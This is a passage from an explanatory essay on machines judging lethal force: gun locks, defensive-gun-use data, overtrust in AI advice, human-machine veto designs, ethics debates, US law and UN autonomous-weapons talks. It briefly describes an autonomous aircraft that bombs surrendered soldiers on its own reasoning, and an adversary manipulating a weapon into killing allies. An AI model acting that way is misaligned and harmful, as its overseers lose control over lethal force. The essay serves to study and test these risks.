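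The high estimates come from William English, a political economist at Georgetown University. For his *2021 National Firearms Survey* (English 2021), a polling firm asked 16,708 gun owners online whether they had ever defended themselves or their property with a gun, "even if it was not fired or displayed". About 31 per cent said yes, equivalent to 25.3 million people nationwide, and they had done so about twice on average. That makes roughly 50 million uses over their lifetimes. English divided this by 30, the average number of years his respondents had been adults, to get 1.67 million a year.

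Azrael and colleagues object that this division works only if people are as likely to use a gun defensively at 70 as at 20, and were as likely to in 1991 as in 2021. The rate of serious violent crime was more than four times as high in 1994 as in 2021, so older owners may be reporting incidents from a more dangerous period. People could also count shooting at animals when answering the question. In more than 30 per cent of the reported incidents, the owner apparently never showed the gun.

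The two surveys also differ in who decides what counts as self-defence. English left this to the gun owner, who, like anyone in a fight, has reasons to describe his own conduct favourably. In an earlier study that Azrael and colleagues describe, researchers asked gun owners to describe their defensive uses and sent the accounts to criminal court judges. In more than half the cases, most of the judges thought the use was probably illegal, even assuming that the owner had told the truth and held the gun legally. *Dual pathways of concealed gun carrying and use from adolescence to adulthood*, a long-running study, found something similar: nearly 30 per cent of people in it said that their first defensive use was against someone who was neither committing a crime nor arguing or fighting with them. If a lock blocked those uses, many of the blocks would be correct.

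Surveys of rare events also have a base-rate problem. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 adults used a gun in self-defence last year, and all 30 report it. If one in 200 of the others wrongly says yes, because they misremember the date or want to look brave, that adds about 500 false reports, and the survey counts about 530 defensive uses instead of 30. False denials could remove at most 30 reports.

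English has repeated his survey with changes. He estimates 2.2 million defensive uses a year in *Brief of Amici Curiae Professor William English* (2026), written in support of people challenging bans on certain semi-automatic rifles. According to American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating* (2026), an article in a National Rifle Association magazine, only 8.4 per cent of the incidents involved animals, so animals explain little of the gap. English also found that in 70.6 per cent of incidents the defence worked so well that there was no crime left to report. He argues that a survey of crime victims would miss such cases, which is partly right. A man who scared a stranger off his drive may not think of himself as a crime victim, but the government survey does count threats, so it should include a robber who ran away.

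Hospital records cast doubt on the high estimates of defensive gun use. According to *Defensive gun use*, a study of news reports, private surveys imply that defenders shoot as many as 200,000 criminals a year, about twice the number of people with gunshot wounds of any kind in hospitals and morgues. But the National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) reports that at least 19 surveys had supported a high estimate and none had matched the government's. According to The Trace (2022), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called an older estimate of 2.5 million defensive uses a year "not plausible" but thought the government's figure was probably too low.

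A more tightly worded survey produced a figure between the two. Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, asked 3,000 adults with access to a gun about four specific acts, such as showing the gun to someone who was threatening them. 8.3 per cent had ever done any of the four, and about 0.7 per cent had shown a gun to a threatening person in the past year. Roughly 100 million American adults have access to a gun, so that would be about 700,000 people, though the percentage rests on only 20 answers, some of which could be false. The true number of defensive uses may well be several times 70,000 and still far below 1.67 million. Nobody knows how many of these uses are lawful, which is the number a tester of gun locks needs.

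### Choosing the threshold

A classifier normally produces a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the gun locks. Let *p* be the probability that the person holding the gun is a mass attacker, *A* the harm done if the gun fires for an attacker, and *D* the harm done if it locks for a defender. Locking the gun does less expected harm than leaving it unlocked when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*A* + *D*).

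If the two harms are equal, the gun should lock when *p* is above 50 per cent. If failing to stop an attacker is nine times as bad as disarming a victim, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the gun should lock even when its user is almost certainly innocent.

The number of defenders also affects *p*. When there are 70,000 defensive uses, 40 per cent of the people whose guns lock are attackers, compared with only 2.8 per cent when there are 1.67 million. The lock breaks even at a weight of about 1.5 to one in the first case and about 35 to one in the second, so at nine to one it does more good than harm only in the first.

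An engineer can also adjust the threshold to trade one error for the other. These rates are invented, but any classifier that makes mistakes faces a trade of this kind:

| Threshold | Attackers stopped | Defenders blocked, of 70,000 | Defenders blocked, of 1.67 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 (80%) | 70 (0.1%) | 1,670 |
| Medium | 475 (95%) | 700 (1%) | 16,700 |
| Low | 495 (99%) | 3,500 (5%) | 83,500 |

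Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 75 more attackers. For each of them, it also blocks 8.4 more defenders on the lower estimate of defensive uses, or 200 more on the higher estimate. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one stops only 20 more attackers, and for each of them it blocks 140 or 3,340 more defenders on the same two estimates. Stopping the last few attackers usually blocks the most defenders per attacker, because those attackers look most like defenders.

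The engineer could try to find the right weight by counting deaths. Suppose that each attacker would have killed four people, so the medium threshold saves 1,900 lives. If 5 per cent of the 16,700 blocked defenders die because their guns lock, that is 835 deaths, and the lock saves more lives than are lost. At 20 per cent, 3,340 defenders die, and the lock causes more deaths than it prevents. Better data could narrow this range.

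But data cannot establish that only deaths matter. If a woman's gun locks while she is being raped and she survives, the calculation would record no harm. Some people also think it is worse for a device to disarm someone who has a right to defend herself than to fail to stop a stranger's crime, while others would count the two deaths equally. Jeong and Lee could defend OBJECTION's extra wrongful acquittals by arguing that courts can correct them, but nobody can correct either of these errors. An engineer can measure how many people each threshold would affect, but a legislature or another body that answers to those people should choose the threshold, because the choice decides who will bear the risk.

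### How well people decide whether to shoot

A machine that makes mistakes may still be better than the person it would replace. Psychologists have measured people's mistakes in deciding whether to shoot with a video game that Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002. The player sees a series of street scenes until a man appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or wallet. The player must quickly press one button to shoot if the man is armed, or another to hold fire if he isn't.

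The form of players' racial bias depended on the time limit. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, players with 630 milliseconds to respond were more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. With 850 milliseconds, the bias appeared mainly in their speed. They were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to hold fire when an unarmed man was Black.

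In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate. Both groups showed racial bias in their speed, but only the public set a lower "decision criterion" for Black targets, meaning they needed less evidence before shooting.

The criterion is a human version of the machine's threshold. Researchers calculate it separately from a player's ability to tell guns from phones, usually written *d*′. If *H* is the share of armed men that a player shoots and *F* the share of unarmed men, then

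*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *c* is the criterion and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A player who shoots 90 per cent of armed men and 10 per cent of unarmed men has a *d*′ of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. One who shoots 95 per cent and 18 per cent has the same *d*′, so he is just as good at recognising a gun. His criterion is −0.36, which means that he is readier to shoot. Training him to recognise guns would not fix that.

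Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026) tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians, using white and Arab men as targets and a time limit of 850 milliseconds. Both groups showed a similar degree of bias against the Arab targets. The volunteers came from police networks in southern Germany and a university's participant pool, so they may not represent either population. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, players shot armed Black men more often than armed white men but treated unarmed men alike. Stelter and colleagues also list studies that found no bias among officers, and one that found bias in the opposite direction.

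These experiments provide a baseline only for recognising weapons. The game counts shooting any armed man as correct, so a player would score a point for killing a plain-clothes officer or a shopkeeper holding off a robber. A machine could beat every police officer at this game without being able to tell a defender from an attacker. A fair comparison would show people and machines the same scenes, including some where the armed man is acting lawfully.

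### When people defer to the machine

Keeping a person in charge is an obvious safeguard, but it works only if he is willing to disagree with the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in two experiments framed as drone warfare. Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
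2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. It chose at random, disagreeing half the time, though the participant didn't know this.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers first reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said it could be wrong. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67.3 per cent of the time. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their original answer. Participants also changed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of the disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second.

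This made them much less accurate. In the first experiment, people's initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it did. After it disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds about as often for a robot on a screen as for a life-sized one in the room. When they disagreed with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, they changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for a humanoid that talked and gestured. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

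Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting. It tested memory for symbols, and the participants weren't soldiers or police. Their confidence in their answers averaged only about 55 per cent, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who has half-forgotten a symbol has good reason to trust a partner he believes is better at the task. The participants' mistake was to believe this without evidence, and an officer using a new system with no published error rate could easily do the same.

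People may be less willing to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, a robot or a human adviser recommended what to do in an ethical dilemma. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and none said they had followed it blindly. But this evidence comes from what participants wrote about their decisions, whereas Holbrook's team recorded decisions before and after the advice. The two results are also compatible, because a soldier might reject a robot's advice on whether killing a bystander is justified and still accept its claim that the person isn't a bystander.

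*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making the same kind of error after the AI was removed. People who have used a faulty threat detector may therefore keep misjudging threats in the same way after it is switched off.

### Four ways to divide the decision

A machine can have several roles in a decision to shoot. It can advise a person who makes the decision. It can be limited to blocking shots that a person starts, as in a gun lock. It can fire unless a person stops it, or it can act alone.

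Some invented numbers show how the errors differ. Suppose that a person working alone makes the wrong decision in 10 per cent of cases, whether the shot would be lawful or not, and the machine does so in 5 per cent. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. When the machine's answer differs from his own, the person gives way two-thirds of the time, as in Holbrook's second experiment. In 1,000 cases where a shot would be unlawful and 1,000 where it would be lawful, the results would be:

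| Arrangement | Unlawful shots fired | Lawful shots withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, no machine | 100 | 100 |
| Machine advises | 67 | 67 |
| Machine may only veto | 5 | 145 |
| Person may only veto, and never gives way | 5 | 145 |
| Person may only veto, and gives way two-thirds of the time | 35 | 82 |
| Machine acts alone | 50 | 50 |

The person does better with the machine's advice than alone, because this machine is more accurate than he is. He still does worse than the machine, because he sometimes overrules it when it is right. If the machine were less accurate than he is, its advice could make his judgments worse, as happened to Holbrook's participants.

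A machine with only a veto prevents nearly all the unlawful shots, since the person and the machine would both have to make the same mistake. But 145 lawful shots are withheld, more than under any arrangement without a veto. That may be acceptable for a soldier on the attack, but a defender can die if a lawful shot is withheld. The figure of five holds only if the person is as careful as he was without the lock. If he expects the lock to catch his mistakes, he may pull the trigger sooner.

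In theory, a person who can only veto produces the same results, because a shot still requires both him and the machine to agree. In practice, a veto is a much weaker safeguard. If he defers to the machine two-thirds of the time, 35 unlawful shots get through instead of five. If he is distracted, or the machine fires before he has understood the scene, he can't object and the number rises to 50. His veto must also reach everyone who could act on the alarm. At Kenwood High School, an alert was cancelled, but the cancellation didn't reach everyone who could act on it.

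The machine acting alone makes the fewest total errors in the table, which is the best argument for it. But this is only because the example assumes that the machine is twice as reliable as a person at judging lawfulness, which no published test has shown. Its mistakes may also be less varied than people's. A soldier who mistakes a crutch for a rifle endangers the people in front of him, but every drone in a fleet running the same software could make that mistake on the same day.

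The table's most doubtful assumption is that the person and the machine make mistakes independently. Bad light, a phone held like a pistol or a van in the way can mislead both. If, whenever the machine makes a mistake, the person makes the same one, giving either a veto stops none of the machine's 50 unlawful shots. A tester therefore has to find out whether the two make mistakes in the same cases, because separate accuracy figures for each can't show this.

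### What a tester should demand

A test needs enough cases to support the claim made for the system. If a lock allows 300 lawful defenders in a row to fire, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it blocks fewer than 1 per cent of lawful defenders. Showing with the same confidence that it blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Easy cases alone could make up these totals, so the tester should also include disputed ones, such as fights in which both people claim self-defence, and report those results separately. If the evidence doesn't show who is right, a confident answer should count as an error.

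Results should be broken down by group because an average can hide a serious failure. If a lock blocks 0.5 per cent of defenders in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population and 5.5 per cent in the remaining tenth, the overall rate is still 1 per cent. *Disparities in the prevalence and reporting of civilian justifiable firearm homicide* notes that Black and Hispanic gun owners are two to three times as likely as white owners to call protection a very or extremely important reason for having a gun. A lock that made more mistakes with them would fail many of the people who rely most on a gun for protection. The tester should measure both kinds of error and vary the race of both the person holding the gun and the person being aimed at.

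The 95 per cent success rate in the gun-lock example would also mean little if the attackers in the test weren't trying to fool the lock. A tester should pay people to try to fool it. They could wear a security guard's uniform, shout "drop the knife" at an unarmed man, or provoke someone off camera and then record his reaction. Some should work for weeks with a copy of the system, as a patient attacker might.

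Testers should also choose settings that the developers didn't use. American Rifleman reports that in English's 2026 survey, 53.3 per cent of defensive gun uses took place outdoors on the owner's property and 25.4 per cent inside the home. A lock developed with actors in a well-lit studio would have to work in a dark yard, including when the threat is an animal such as a bear.

Finally, the people who will use the system should take part in the test, under realistic time pressure. The tester can borrow Holbrook's method, which is to record each officer's own judgement, have the machine sometimes give a wrong answer, and count how often the officer follows it. Stelter's team found that German officers trusted Arab men less than civilians did, so an officer might accept a false alarm more readily when it concerns an Arab man. The tester can check this by giving the same false alarm about men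 of different backgrounds. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only when they ask. A similar approach reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The test could measure whether it would work for an officer with two seconds to decide, by running the same scenes with and without the delay.

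## Whether machines should make this judgement at all

Suppose a system passed all these tests and made fewer mistakes than the soldiers and police officers who took part. Some people would want it in service at once, but others would still object because they think a human should decide whether to kill someone, even if a machine would decide more accurately. Most of this argument has been about autonomous weapons, though parts of it also apply to police systems and to guns that lock themselves.

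### Fewer mistakes and less harm

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, made the military case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 per cent would have treated all of them as insurgents. A robot would not act out of revenge for dead friends. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire for longer than a soldier could while it makes sure of its target. Arkin expected robots to avoid the kind of thinking that made the crew of the *Vincennes* mistake a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. He thought they would behave better than people, though not perfectly.

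The point about self-protection would hold even if the robot could see no better than a soldier. But it supports taking soldiers out of danger, which a remote-controlled robot also does. The Americans who tracked Zemari Ahmadi around Kabul by drone were out of his reach and still killed him by mistake, so removing personal danger prevents only some mistakes. The rest of Arkin's case depends on robots eventually perceiving and reasoning better than soldiers do, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can. His argument also applies poorly to civilian self-defence. Even if a gun's software makes the judgement, the woman holding the gun could be killed while she waits, so she can't hold fire as an expendable robot can.

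In his Verfassungsblog article, Zaid Al-Ali makes a related case for guns that block unlawful shots. Many legal systems require new cars to have automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if a crash is likely and the driver doesn't react. Regulators also require oxygen valves that don't fit the connectors for other gases, so that a health worker can't give a patient the wrong gas, by accident or on purpose. Al-Ali argues that if the law may remove those choices, it may also remove the choice to shoot at civilians. He accepts that some killers would find another method, because he judges the guns by their effect on total harm. He points out that people fit steering-wheel locks even though a determined thief can tow the car away.

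The valve is a weak comparison, because it doesn't have to recognise anything and nobody has a good reason to override it. Emergency braking is closer, since its software can misclassify a shadow as a pedestrian. But drivers almost never have a lawful reason to run someone over, and an unnecessary stop usually does little damage. Legislators can reasonably ignore the rare driver who has to force her way past carjackers, but they can't ignore self-defence when they regulate guns, because it is the main reason Americans give for owning one. Al-Ali's comparison is therefore a better argument for a lock that blocks shots at children, which are rarely lawful, than for one that judges every shot.

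The total harm also doesn't show who suffers it. Nearly everyone who drives also crosses the road, so roughly the same people bear the risks and get the benefits of automatic braking. But a lock on every gun would shift some of the risk from people attackers would have shot to people who need a gun to survive an attack.

### Objections that might outlast the errors

Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, two philosophers who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, object to autonomous weapons for reasons that don't depend on how often the weapons make mistakes.

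In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argues that the laws of war already assume human judgement, because they give people the tasks of distinguishing civilians from fighters and weighing civilian deaths against military gain. He also argues from the rights to life and due process that the state may override a person's right to life only in limited conditions, and that somebody has to determine in each case that those conditions are met. He concludes that people have a duty, in peacetime as well as in war, never to let a machine start using lethal force unless somebody has made that determination.

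Greater accuracy in machines would not refute this argument, but it would increase the number of lives lost by following it. If soldiers patrolling a valley would wrongly kill ten farmers in a year and a machine would wrongly kill two, following Asaro's duty would mean eight more deaths. He could reply that soldiers should make the decision using the machine's information, which might prevent most of those deaths. That works only if they neither ignore the machine nor simply obey it, and Holbrook's participants often obeyed.

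His argument is most persuasive about the parts of the legal test that call for a value judgement. A machine can be more accurate than people about whether the second man in the car park has a knife, because that is a question of fact. But the law leaves jurors and judges to decide how much risk a defender should accept before shooting, so a machine can't be more accurate than people about that. If programs took over these decisions, nobody would be left to set the standard for measuring the programs. A program trained on Chinese verdicts from before 2020 might have predicted them perfectly, but it could not have decided that the courts were too hard on defenders.

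In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow considers who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed a column of enemy soldiers who had clearly surrendered. The programmers could say that they had warned the military about the system's limits and could not predict its choices. The officer who sent the aircraft could say that he did not control what it did. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that using such a weapon is wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for every death. He compares robots with child soldiers, who act outside their commanders' full control but are too young to be blamed themselves.

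A machine that rarely erred would still sometimes kill the wrong person, so Sparrow's argument also still applies. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that engineers already deal with this problem. Regulators decide how often a product may fail. They are responsible if they set that limit badly, and whoever makes or uses a product is responsible if it exceeds the limit. This reply is convincing for a drone that misjudges its height and hits a building, but less so for Sparrow's aircraft, which had its own reasons for bombing the prisoners.

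Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, turned to policing in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016). Soldiers may kill someone for being an enemy fighter, but police may intentionally kill someone only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer therefore has to consider whether anything milder would work on this suspect at this moment. Heyns argued that nobody can program that decision in advance, and that machines without meaningful human control should not use force on people, even with less lethal weapons. He also thought that using such a machine on a suspect would violate the suspect's dignity by treating him as a mere target.

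The first of these arguments would fail if a machine really could assess the alternatives, but the argument from dignity would still hold. Critics of the dignity argument point out that soldiers fire artillery at map coordinates without considering anyone as an individual, so using a machine that examined each target might be more respectful. But police don't use artillery and normally face a suspect who can speak to them, hesitate or give up, so Heyns has good grounds for wanting a person there to respond.

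*A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons, in both war and policing, threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, as well as human dignity and protection from discrimination. Greater accuracy would help with some of these, since fewer innocent people would die and testers could check whether the remaining errors fell evenly across groups. It would do less for people who stay away from a protest because armed machines are watching it, and it might even harm privacy. A machine might need years of emergency calls, hospital visits and messages to recognise that an abused woman is defending herself, and it would have to hold the same records on millions of people who never touch a gun.

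### A machine that may only forbid force

Several of these objections are weaker if a machine may forbid force but never authorise it. A person still decides to shoot and is responsible for it, as Asaro and Sparrow want, and the machine adds a second check. Al-Ali's limited-target firearms would work this way.

But a wrongful veto can leave a victim defenceless. If the abused partner's pistol locks while the man is attacking her, she may die without the machine having fired a shot. The lock takes away her means of saving herself, much as a person would by holding her arm down. Its supporters therefore can't distinguish it from an autonomous weapon by saying that the weapon kills while the lock merely fails to help, as a bystander might. Anyone who defends the middle position has to explain why this death matters less than one from a machine's bullet, or accept that refusing force can be as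 serious a decision as using it.

The position is easier to defend where a machine's refusal to use force does little harm. If an armed robot doesn't attack, its side usually loses an opportunity. If a police officer's gun won't fire at an unarmed suspect climbing a fence, as Edward Garner was, the suspect may escape. Neither refusal leaves someone facing a knife with a weapon that won't work, although the officer's gun would have to correctly identify the suspect as harmless.

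A designer could also let the user overrule the machine. The gun might not fire on the first pull of the trigger, but show a warning and fire on the second. Al-Ali's panicking soldier would get a moment to see that the shadow was a child. A woman under attack would lose perhaps half a second, which is dangerous but better than having a gun that won't fire. A school shooter would pull the trigger twice, so an override suits a gun meant to prevent mistakes but would not stop the crime that prompted Al-Ali's article.

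The line between forbidding and authorising is also hard to draw. In one version of the rules that Bringsjord and colleagues wrote, the gun locks unless the program can prove that the shot is justified, so unlocking it is a form of permission. Even if a gun fires by default, its owner may take the absence of a block as approval. After a doubtful killing, his lawyer could tell the jury that the software had examined the victim and had not blocked the shot. A legislature that wanted machines only to forbid force would need to keep that argument out of court.

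### American law and guns that limit their owners

Few people would choose a gun that might stop them from firing. According to *Technologies of Violence*, an article in the Texas Law Review, markets produce too little of anything whose benefits go mainly to people other than the buyer. A limited-target gun is an extreme example, because its owner would pay for it and risk having it lock when it shouldn't, while strangers got most of the protection. The usual remedy is to require such products by law. American regulators made rear-view cameras compulsory after finding that drivers who had never used them greatly undervalued them.

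A similar requirement for civilian guns would have to satisfy the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people keep guns at home unloaded and either dismantled or trigger-locked, because it stopped residents from using them in self-defence. The Court said that it was not casting doubt on storage laws meant to prevent accidents. Nobody has a right to commit murder, so a lock that blocked only murders would not restrict anything the amendment protects, and the constitutional dispute would be about the lock's mistakes.

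Another obstacle is that, since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the government has had to show that a gun law fits the country's tradition of regulating firearms, and no gun in 1791 could recognise a target. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court said that a modern law must follow the principles behind older ones but doesn't have to match any of them exactly. It let the government disarm a man because a court had found that he posed a credible threat to someone else. Supporters of a gun lock could say that it, too, disarms only dangerous people. Opponents could reply that Rahimi was subject to a court order, whereas a lock disarms people instantly and without a hearing.

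Lower courts have already ruled on simpler devices. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld California's rule that new pistols must stamp an identifying mark on each cartridge case they fire. After *Bruen*, a federal judge blocked that rule in *Boland v. Bonta* (2023), along with a requirement for a mechanism that stops a pistol from firing when its magazine is removed. California appealed. *Technologies of Violence* warns that some courts may quickly protect new and more powerful weapons while *Bruen*'s historical test limits new safety requirements.

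The amendment would be much less of an obstacle to limits on the government's own weapons. An army or a police department could order limited-target rifles as soon as someone made reliable ones. Al-Ali suggests starting with research money and preferences in public purchasing, and making the technology compulsory only after it has been shown to work.

A plan that openly ended in compulsory limited-target guns could provoke resistance, even if the requirement were distant. Stevenson (2020), in *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment*, describes such a reaction to guns that only their owners can fire. Legislators had arranged for a ban on all other guns to follow once these went on sale. Gun owners boycotted manufacturers and dealers in response, and the industry largely abandoned the idea. In 2019 New Jersey passed a milder law to promote such guns.

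Stevenson also warns that safety features can make people less careful. For example, the owner of a limited-target gun might point it at his children because he trusts it not to fire.

### Who would answer for a wrong judgement

The shooter is the first person who might be held responsible. A gun's failure to lock would not make an unlawful shot lawful, so a murderer would be as guilty as he is now. A frightened homeowner would have a better excuse if the software had wrongly told him that a visitor was armed, since that could make his mistaken belief reasonable. So would a police officer, because American courts judge an officer on what he knew at the time. If a sensible officer would have believed the alert, the victim's family would have to seek redress from someone else.

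Someone harmed by an officer's use of force might sue the officer's employer. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable when its own policy causes a violation of constitutional rights, but not merely because it employs the person responsible. An order to treat every alert from the machine as an armed threat would be a policy. A city that left officers to decide for themselves would be harder to sue, even if it knew they usually followed the machine.

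The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 gives gun makers unusual protection by barring most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. It allows claims about defects, but if someone fires the gun in committing a deliberate crime, the Act treats that crime as the only cause of the harm. If a limited-target gun failed to lock for a school shooter, its maker would probably be protected from lawsuits by the victims' families. If the gun wrongly locked and its owner died, her family could argue that a defect killed her, because no criminal would have fired the gun. Manufacturers would therefore have a financial reason to make guns that lock less readily. Courts have not had to decide either kind of case.

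Companies that arm the American military have a different defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), they generally avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about.

A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent crimes that he knew, or should have known, his subordinates were committing. A drone can't commit a crime, so he would be responsible only for his own decision to launch it. Most war crimes also require intent or knowledge. If he had good reason to believe that an area contained only enemy soldiers, the death of a farmer who walked into it would usually not be a crime. He would be much easier to convict if he knew that the drone could not recognise farmers and sent it to a village anyway.

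The state can still be held responsible when no individual is to blame. Under international law it is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation when they break the laws of war, though victims abroad can seldom force it to pay. Someone attacked while a legally required lock disabled her gun would also struggle to get compensation. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. Many lower courts make an exception where officials created or increased the danger, and her lawyers would argue that the state did so by disarming her.

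Better records could at least show whether the person or the software made the mistake. Stevenson describes guns that record the angle and location of every shot, like the black box in a car. He adds that an owner who expects the record to clear him may be more willing to shoot.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a commander's judgement about where and when to launch a weapon may be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. Someone must also determine that using the weapon will comply with the law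 of war and the rules of engagement.

Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. According to Senator Gallego's (2026) letter to the Defense Secretary, the procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow someone to stop them, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

Gallego wrote because the directive was about to change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 requirements may no longer apply in full. Gallego objected that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead weapons to kill American troops, allies or local civilians. He also feared that an adversary might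 trick a hastily built weapon into causing such deaths to get the host country to expel American forces.

Written rules may also have limited effect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the directive. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

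The directive's definition creates another gap. Under it, a program that ranks thousands of people as suspected militants is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves every strike, even if he spends only 20 seconds on each name. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that guides an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

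### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the draft also recognises that responsibility cannot pass to machines. That rules out holding the weapon responsible, but leaves open whether the operator, the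 commander or someone else is. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, then gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They are to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and a binding protocol is one possibility. Governments did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some had objected even to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports.

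The Red Cross had wanted a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In a statement that Anews quotes, it regretted the outcome and said that "the imperative to act remains". It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would largely settle the question of machine judgement in war, because if autonomous weapons could attack only objects such as tanks and missiles, none would have to decide by itself whether a farmer with a rifle was joining an ambush.

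Many governments also want a treaty. Seven, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). By August, 66 of the convention's parties, just over half, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

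The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to a Swiss broadcaster's report relayed by Yeni Şafak. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* sets out the American legal position most clearly. The duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm fall on people, since a weapon can't have duties. The law therefore requires the people using a weapon to comply, but doesn't require the weapon to make legal judgements. In an older statement, archived alongside Wood's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the US delegation insisted on separating "ethical considerations on the one hand and legal requirements on the other". On this view, Heyns's concern for dignity may be a serious moral point without being a legal rule.

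The American position offers one answer to Asaro's demand for human judgement, which is that a person exercises it before launch. But whoever sends the drone can judge only an area and a type of target, not a particular person who arrives later. Asaro asks for a decision in each case, so he would not accept this.

Russia has defended the existing forum while resisting new law. At the General Assembly's 80th session, its delegate welcomed the experts' work and called for more countries to join the convention, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new limits on these weapons, because existing humanitarian law was enough. Existing law does apply to them, but supporters of a treaty doubt that its general duties to distinguish and to take precautions make clear enough to a drone's designers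 or operators what they may not do.

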